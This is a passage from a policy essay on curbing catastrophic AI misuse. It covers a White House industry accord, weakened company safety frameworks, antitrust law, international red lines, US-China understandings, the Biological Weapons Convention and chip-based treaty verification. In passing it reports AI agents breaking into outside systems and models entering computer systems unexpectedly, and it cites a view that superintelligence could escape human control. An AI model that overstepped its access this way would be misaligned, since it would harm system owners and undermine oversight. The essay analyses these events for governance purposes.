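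Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this gave the task force until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. The task force commissioned a report on AI risk that will cover biosecurity and cybersecurity, and set up a working group on the Accord. It discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents.

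Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, will build the system through which companies report breaches, jailbreaks and other problems. Such early warnings would be useful, especially about thefts of weights that state laws may not cover. But Anthropic may be less candid with a department that has blacklisted it.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes the 3 December meeting that produced the first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet.

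These dates give outsiders something definite to check. The order is odd, though, because the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably apply. The process the White House described also concentrates on models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways, which reflects the summer's accidents more than the danger that a person will ask for help with a weapon. A company could meet the December deadline without improving its biological filters.

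### How promises weaken

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

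Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The payoff table partly supports this. A company that waits while its rival releases gets the worst result, and the public may still face a dangerous model. But a company with a long lead can wait without losing much.

The new version's weakness is that it releases Anthropic from the promise when the race is close, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. The company has still shown some restraint since the change, pausing some of its own work in August 2026.

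OpenAI's framework explicitly lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities (quoted in Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*). OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

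OpenAI says the last two conditions are meant to avoid "a race to the bottom". They do prevent two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other, since neither can go below the other. But if a third company releases a model with hardly any safeguards, both could lower their own safeguards to slightly above that level. The only remaining limit would be OpenAI's own judgement about the overall risk.

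Coggins and colleagues classified each clause of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by whether it demands, requests or allows an action. They concluded that the framework requests evaluations of some risks but demands none, and doesn't guarantee any particular measure to reduce those risks. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive appoints its members, can reject its advice and can decide without it. OpenAI says the chief executive can act without the group's advice so that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse the chief executive's decision.

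Their point about the chief executive is strong because it rests on the framework's own words. Some of their other points are weaker. They count only demands that nobody can get around, and any voluntary document would fail that test. They also argue that the chief executive, Sam Altman, helps lead the board's safety committee, but they cite a 2024 announcement of its formation, and Altman left the committee that September.

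Since their study, California has begun requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a broken promise can now lead to a fine. This makes the exceptions in a framework more important, because if it lets the chief executive overrule the safety group, doing so may not count as a breach. A developer might also write vaguer promises to avoid liability, so a regulator should compare each new version with the last.

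### The antitrust problem

Competing AI companies that agree to hold back products may break US antitrust law, which forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge most others by their effect on competition. An agreement to delay releases closely resembles one to limit output.

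Companies cannot easily defend an agreement that limits competition by arguing that it improves safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the law does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful.

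On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this makes a subscription less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly agreed with the essay on the day it appeared.

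The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, as Huamani reports. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They complain that the companies chose "collective restraint" over "individual accountability".

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that an agreement exists, because a company can praise a proposal without promising to carry it out. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November won't help them show that anyone slowed down. Their general concern is still reasonable, because rivals that could jointly decide how fast to improve their products might use that power to save money while claiming to act for safety.

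Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption. Both positions are defensible, because the legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. The ratings below are a rough guide to that risk under US law.

| Action | Legal risk | Why, and how to reduce it |
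|---|---|---|
| Slowing down alone, or asking the government for a rule | Very low | Rivals make no agreement that limits competition |
| Sharing threat information | Low | It helps each company protect its service. Each should decide separately whether to ban a customer, and leave out prices and release plans |
| Common tests and evaluators | Low to moderate | Rivals often set technical standards together. Small developers should be able to take part and see the standard |
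| Minimum safeguards before release | Moderate | Each company can still release when it is ready, but the minimum must have a technical basis and must not serve to delay everyone |
| Agreed release dates or a joint pause | High | Customers lose products that competition would have given them |

The two federal antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns, which supports the low rating for threat information. Common standards need more care. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) says that the Accord signatories' promise to "meet regularly to establish standards" may raise antitrust concerns. Smaller developers were already unhappy in August about unpublished federal rules for the most capable models (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026).

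The promise that would work best in the payoff table also carries the most legal risk. A promise to hold back as long as the other company does gives both companies a reason to wait, but a court could read it as an agreement to restrict supply.

Approval from officials would not protect companies from antitrust liability. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, helps lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), but private customers can still sue for three times their losses. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that tacit approval by government employees gave no immunity. A dependable exemption would therefore have to come from Congress, which could limit it to discussions of specified catastrophic dangers, require a government observer, and set it to expire after a few years. A law that imposed the same minimum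 safeguards on everyone would be simpler, because companies would not need to agree on anything.

### Four questions to ask of a voluntary agreement

| Agreement | Is the duty specific? | Who checks? | Are results published? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | The duty to publish a framework is. The duty to reduce risks "sufficiently" is not | Mostly the companies themselves | The frameworks are | Criticism, or a fine if a law also applies |
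| Frontier Model Forum sharing | Partly, since each member has to recognise what is worth sharing | The members | No, and some details would help attackers | The other members' trust |
| Embedded evaluators | Only if the company defines their access in writing | The evaluators | Only if they are free to publish | Embarrassment, if they can speak |
| White House Accord | The deadlines are. The strength of the controls is not | An auditor the company hires | The Accord doesn't require it | No set penalty |

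A duty in an agreement between companies means little unless it is precise enough to breach and someone outside the company would know about a breach. Even an evaluator with complete access can't do much with a vague duty.

After 31 January 2027, anyone assessing the Accord can ask each signatory who its auditor is, what the auditor was allowed to examine, and which problems remain unfixed after the agreed date. A company could answer the first two questions in full, and at least say how many problems remain, without telling an attacker anything useful.

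## Agreements between states

National rules leave a gap if an attacker can use a model from another country. A prominent campaign asked governments to close that gap by the end of 2026.

### What the Global Call asks for

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run it. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including former heads of state and senior staff of AI companies. They urge governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

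Governments had not agreed on red lines for AI by early December. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes a timetable more modest than its headline demand. Its last step for 2026 is either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. A working treaty would take much longer. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the kind of inspectorate the campaign wants, took effect four years after states began signing it.

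The campaign gives examples of prohibited uses, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, and of prohibited behaviours. One of the two behaviours that concern catastrophic misuse is deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction". This is broader than IDAIS's 2024 wording, which covered only systems that "substantially" increase people's ability to design such weapons. Almost any capable model facilitates some step of the work, if only by explaining textbook biology, so "facilitate" would need a baseline and a threshold before anyone could apply it.

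The example on cyberattacks is less restrictive. It would ban the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, so a developer that controlled access could keep such an agent. The campaign doesn't endorse any of its examples and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That probably made it easier to collect signatures, but it postponed the hardest part of the work.

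The campaign proposes three levels of enforcement. A treaty would set common rules, national governments would license developers and punish violations, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check compliance.

The organisers report that the same six dangers, including help with weapons and offensive cyber abilities, came up independently at each of their workshops. But workshop attendees are not a random sample, and other supporters of red lines have different priorities. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulative systems, but not weapons. A government could therefore endorse "red lines" at a summit without agreeing to any rule on biological weapons.

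### How far governments have come

The UN's main forum on the subject is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in 2025 along with a scientific panel. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. At the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as four priorities, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

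The first meeting of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance could not have produced a treaty, because its mandate was "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The campaign had hoped for an outcome document with clear and verifiable red lines, but the co-chairs instead published a summary of the discussion. The recurring themes CADE lists are gaps in access to AI, infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children and cooperation, none of which is a prohibition.

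The United States opposes the UN process. It stayed away from the Dialogue's launch in 2025 and argued that global governance would stifle innovation (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). In September 2026, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). A UN agreement without the United States would leave out many of the most capable models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based there.

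Governments also disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, an interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, describes the sharpest division as the one between the few countries that lead AI development and the poorer countries that don't. This division was visible at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Guterres asked states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The summit's closing document urged governments and companies to invest in AI capacity in the Global South (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)).

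Guterres's new deadline falls almost a year after the Global Call's, and he leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Some of the groundwork discussed at Bridgetown would help prevent misuse even without a treaty. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) mentions common terminology, comparable assessments and shared lessons from serious incidents. States can't agree on how much uplift to permit until their testers measure it the same way.

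#### What the talks on autonomous weapons suggest

States have discussed one possible red line, on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

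Much of the argument has been over definitions. Bruun and colleagues describe disputes about whether the rules should cover only lethal weapons, and whether a weapon has to identify a target as well as select it to be covered. The wording matters because each version includes some countries' existing weapons and leaves out others. Negotiators would face similar arguments over what counts as help with a biological weapon.

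A ban on AI help with biological weapons has one large advantage over a ban on autonomous weapons. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons, while several major powers openly want autonomous ones.

### What states have agreed

The agreements of 2026 differ a good deal in how much anyone has put in writing.

| Agreement | Participants | What is in writing | What depends on officials' descriptions |
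|---|---|---|---|
| A Coruña declaration on military AI, February | 35 states, but neither the United States nor China | A non-binding declaration | Nothing |
| Channel for AI incidents, and an AI dialogue, September | United States and China | A separate statement from each government, in similar terms | What the dialogue would cover |
| Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, November | United States and China | News reports quote no agreed text | All of it |

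The A Coruña declaration came from a series of summits on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. It may influence how the 35 signatories use AI, but it doesn't commit the two leading AI powers and has little to do with misuse by private groups.

#### The incident channel

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue to continue in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

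A communication channel between governments could stop one country from mistaking a crime or an accident for an act of war. If criminals used an American model to shut down Chinese hospitals, Beijing would see an attack from American servers, and Washington would need a quick, credible way to explain what had happened. Christopher LaRoche made a similar argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* after OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems.

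The wording leaves open what an "incident" is. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether it would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. For preventing catastrophic misuse, the most useful definition would include stolen weights and evidence that a group was using a model to build a weapon. Both governments would then have reason to call before anyone was hurt. But a company whose model had been stolen might not want its government to tell a rival government, and its own government might not want to either.

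#### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

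China's official news agency gave a vaguer account. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the agency reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Bessent described a rule for armed forces, while Xi's reported words could apply to any AI system and commit nobody to a particular act.

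The two governments have not explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out. It leaves at least six things undefined:

- Which decisions it covers. The first half of Bessent's sentence covers "any" military decision and the second only "major" actions.
- What makes an action major, which could depend on the number of deaths, the type of weapon or the rank of the officer who would normally approve it.
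- What a person has to do. Choosing the target is very different from approving a machine's choice in two seconds.
- When a person has to do it. Bessent also spoke of "launching" an operation, which might leave later decisions to software.
- Whether cyberattacks count as military operations.
- Who would check, and what would follow a breach.

The Shenzhen understanding has a precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* calls that statement brief and non-binding, but more than the two governments had managed on any other shared problem in 15 years. The nuclear statement is narrower than the Shenzhen understanding and much clearer, because everybody knows what a nuclear weapon is.

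Even a precise version of the Shenzhen understanding would do little against the small group described in the first section, because that group is not an army. It also would not stop a government from using AI to design a weapon, as long as a person later decided whether to use the weapon.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, already contains most of a red line on biological weapons. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban therefore covers a toxin intended for a weapon whether it was extracted from a plant or designed by a scientist or an AI model.

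This reliance on purpose has kept the Convention up to date without a list of banned agents. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) concludes that the definition can adapt to future technology. Relying on purpose makes the Convention broad, but it also makes individual projects difficult to judge. Anthropic, for example, could not establish purpose in its five biological cases.

Although the Biological Weapons Convention binds only states, it requires each member to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons by anyone on its territory. A government that let a company sell a model that could guide users through this work would arguably be neglecting that duty. Members could adopt this interpretation at a review conference, which would be much quicker than negotiating a new treaty. They would then have to decide which safeguards the duty to prevent requires.

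#### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for verifying that its members comply. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recounts that the Soviet Union began a massive secret weapons programme immediately after signing, and that South Africa and Iraq also broke the rules. Countries that complied did not anticipate the violations.

Biological facilities are hard to inspect even when a state admits inspectors. Georgetown Security Studies Review explains that weapons work often looks the same as legitimate research, laboratories have commercial secrets to protect, and staff can clean up before inspectors arrive. Negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

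In 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to examine new measures, "including possible legally binding measures" (Littlewood and Lentzos (2024), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*). In his 2025 speech to the UN, Trump unexpectedly proposed using AI to help verify compliance with the Convention. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged members to use the political opening instead of focusing on the plan's details. AI could help analysts compare a country's declarations with its publications and purchases, but it couldn't give inspectors access to a laboratory that the country refused to open.

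A rule on AI that relied on the Biological Weapons Convention would share its difficulty in detecting violations. Weapons design is harder to find than a factory, because a state could run a model on its own computers in a military building, with no fermenters for a satellite to photograph. The rule would not make this violation easier to detect and would add little to a promise the state was already breaking.

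The weakness matters less for misuse by private groups. The Soviet government hid its programme because it wanted the weapons. Hardly any government wants terrorists on its territory to have them, so states can more often rely on each other to enforce the ban. Inspectors would mainly need to check whether the country had adequate laws and enforced them, and much of that evidence is public. A careless government is still a problem, particularly if its companies would lose customers by adopting strict safeguards.

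### Lewis's case against an agreement

James Lewis (2026) makes the most direct argument against a new agreement in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a US think tank. He sets out conditions for success and doubts that governments can meet them.

**Both sides must fear the same thing.** Lewis points out that American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and had lived through the Cuban Missile Crisis. AI has caused no comparable shock. But the American and Chinese governments have less reason to disagree about terrorists than about each other's armies. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* argues that non-state groups with AI could threaten both countries. China's AI safety framework, updated in September 2025, warns that AI could lower the barriers to making biological weapons. American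 and Chinese non-governmental bodies have issued a joint statement on reducing biological risks, published by NTI. These are signs of shared concern, but policy warnings are much weaker than the fear that followed the missile crisis.

**Both sides must want to act on it.** In August, Lewis thought that China and Russia were unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. The September and November meetings made this partly out of date for China, but they produced talks rather than limits, and Russia took no part. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the American and Chinese governments' belief in AI's competitive value "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Lewis's view still holds for binding limits, but less so for practical cooperation.

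**Negotiations should start with only a few countries.** Each additional participant makes agreement harder, and Lewis considers the UN the wrong place to start. The autonomous weapons talks are evidence for his view. The Global Call replies that coalitions of smaller countries produced treaties such as the ban on landmines without the largest military powers. That precedent doesn't fit AI well, because a coalition without the United States and China would exclude most leading developers. It would be better for those two to begin and invite others later. The Biological Weapons Convention already has a broad membership, so for biological weapons the two governments would only need to agree on how to apply it to AI.

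An agreement must have the support of national leaders. Lewis adds that China might enter negotiations to hold back the United States, for example by proposing a limit that caught American systems but not Chinese ones. This is a serious objection to caps on computing power, since one side will always be closer to the cap. It is much weaker against a rule that every developer must prevent its models from helping with biological weapons, because neither country needs that help to stay ahead. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise argues against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation.

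**The rule must not seriously hinder legitimate work.** Lewis recalls that negotiators once considered restrictions on breweries, because the same equipment can produce biological weapons. A rule on AI could limit this problem by requiring safeguards instead of banning a technology. Developers already make answers to some biology questions available to everyone and restrict others to vetted scientists. Governments would still disagree about borderline research and about whose scientists should be eligible for vetting.

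**Each side must be able to check that the other is complying.** Lewis notes that remote verification is difficult without consent. For example, in 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan because satellite pictures and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. This is his strongest point, and the next part of this section discusses it.

Lewis also doubts that the danger is as great as the campaigners fear. He argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use and may infect the attacker, and that AI doesn't change this. As examples of past use, he mentions only attacks on a salad bar and a subway car, omitting Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The risk of infecting one's own side should deter most governments, but it would not deter a group that didn't care who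 died.

### How states could check one another

The most detailed proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements were not designed mainly to prevent misuse. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than people at all intellectual tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that such a system would probably escape human control. They mention misuse as a further reason for a halt.

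Their methods are still useful to anyone who wants to know what an inspector could find out.

| Method | What it could reveal | How a state might evade it | Value against a small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | The chips, data centres and training runs that a state admits to having | Leave some out | Almost none |
| Inspections | Whether a site matches its declaration | Refuse access to military sites | Little, unless someone already suspects an address |
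| Tracking chips | Where new chips go after they leave the factory | Smuggle them, or use chips sold before tracking began | Little, because the group needs very few |
| Checks on what chips compute | Whether they are training a new model or running an existing one | Tamper with the monitor, or divide the work among small sites | Some, but only with very intrusive checks |

The methods work best together. Suppose a state declares 90,000 AI chips, but factory and shipping records show it received 100,000. The missing 10,000 might be broken, smuggled elsewhere or running in a secret data centre. Inspectors could ask about the missing chips, and the state would have to produce them or explain the difference.

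Tracking new chips is practical because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Older chips are harder to track. To locate them, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one state demands to see a particular site. They would then ban anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

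At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to see how people were using them. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips could later do some of this monitoring. If neither side trusted those mechanisms, Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that, as a last resort, each country could switch off its chips and let its rival's inspectors confirm it. That would be convincing, but it would also prevent people from using the chips for medicine or business.

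Military data centres are likely to be the hardest problem. A government with nothing to hide may still refuse to let a rival inspect them, so the rival can't tell from a refusal whether the government is hiding something.

### Why training is easier to check than misuse

Training a leading model takes so many chips that it is hard to hide. The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Its upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a hundredth of the American states' threshold, so it would ban training new models far smaller than today's leading ones.

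The time a training run needs depends on the number of chips:

Time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

The table assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 can manage in training at low numerical precision.

| Size of training run | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | 7 days | 3 hours | 8 minutes |
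| 10²⁴ operations | 2 years | 12 days | 14 hours |
| 10²⁶ operations | 198 years | 3 years | 58 days |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could pass the lower limit in a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Nobody could secretly train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations on so few chips. To train one in two months, a state would have to hide about 20,000 chips and their power supply.

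This advantage will shrink as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need only 10²⁴ after about four years at the slow rate, or a little over one year at the fast rate. The treaty would therefore also restrict some research, but compliance would be even harder to verify because inspectors would have to find out what scientists were thinking. Developers might also learn to spread one training run across many small sites.

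Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per active parameter for each token it processes. If a model uses 100 billion parameters at a time and a group exchanges ten million tokens with it, the exchange takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. This is one fifty-millionth of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and a single chip could complete it in less than an hour at the speed assumed in the table.

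The group would also stay within the draft treaty's limits, because it trains nothing and the eight-chip server described in the section on screening is half the size that would have to move to a monitored facility. Under the treaty, people could continue to run existing models, so any model that could already help someone make a weapon would still be available, with or without its original safeguards.

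To catch such a group through its computing, inspectors would have to monitor small machines everywhere and look at what people were asking AI models. Barnett describes two versions, in which monitors either search for prohibited work, such as developing biological weapons, or confirm that chips run only approved models. He considers either much harder than preventing dangerous models from being trained. Either would also give governments a powerful means of surveillance, a serious drawback for a system that a group could evade with one unregistered server.

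Destroying a dangerous model afterwards isn't a reliable alternative, because a state could delete every copy it knew of and still be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so.

An agreement against misuse should concentrate on the few points where a government can see what a developer does: tests before release, safeguards on a public service, and the decision to publish weights. Other countries can check part of this without sending inspectors. Anyone can use a foreign chatbot or download a foreign open-weight model, so the American and Chinese governments could each test whether the other's public models refuse requests for help with weapons.

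States would need comparable tests for their results to mean much. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify arms control, and proposes that American and Chinese experts exchange methods of testing models for biological and chemical risks. The test questions are sensitive because they show what each government considers dangerous. The two sides could share the scoring method and the broad subjects and keep the questions private.

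Suppose China reported that an American model had answered 40% of the dangerous questions in a Chinese test, while the American developer claimed that the model refused 95% of such questions. The two governments would have something specific to discuss in their dialogue, and the developer could look for the reason the results differed. Such tests would cover the models that a small group is most likely to use, though not those that an army or a company kept to itself. The two governments could start testing without a treaty.
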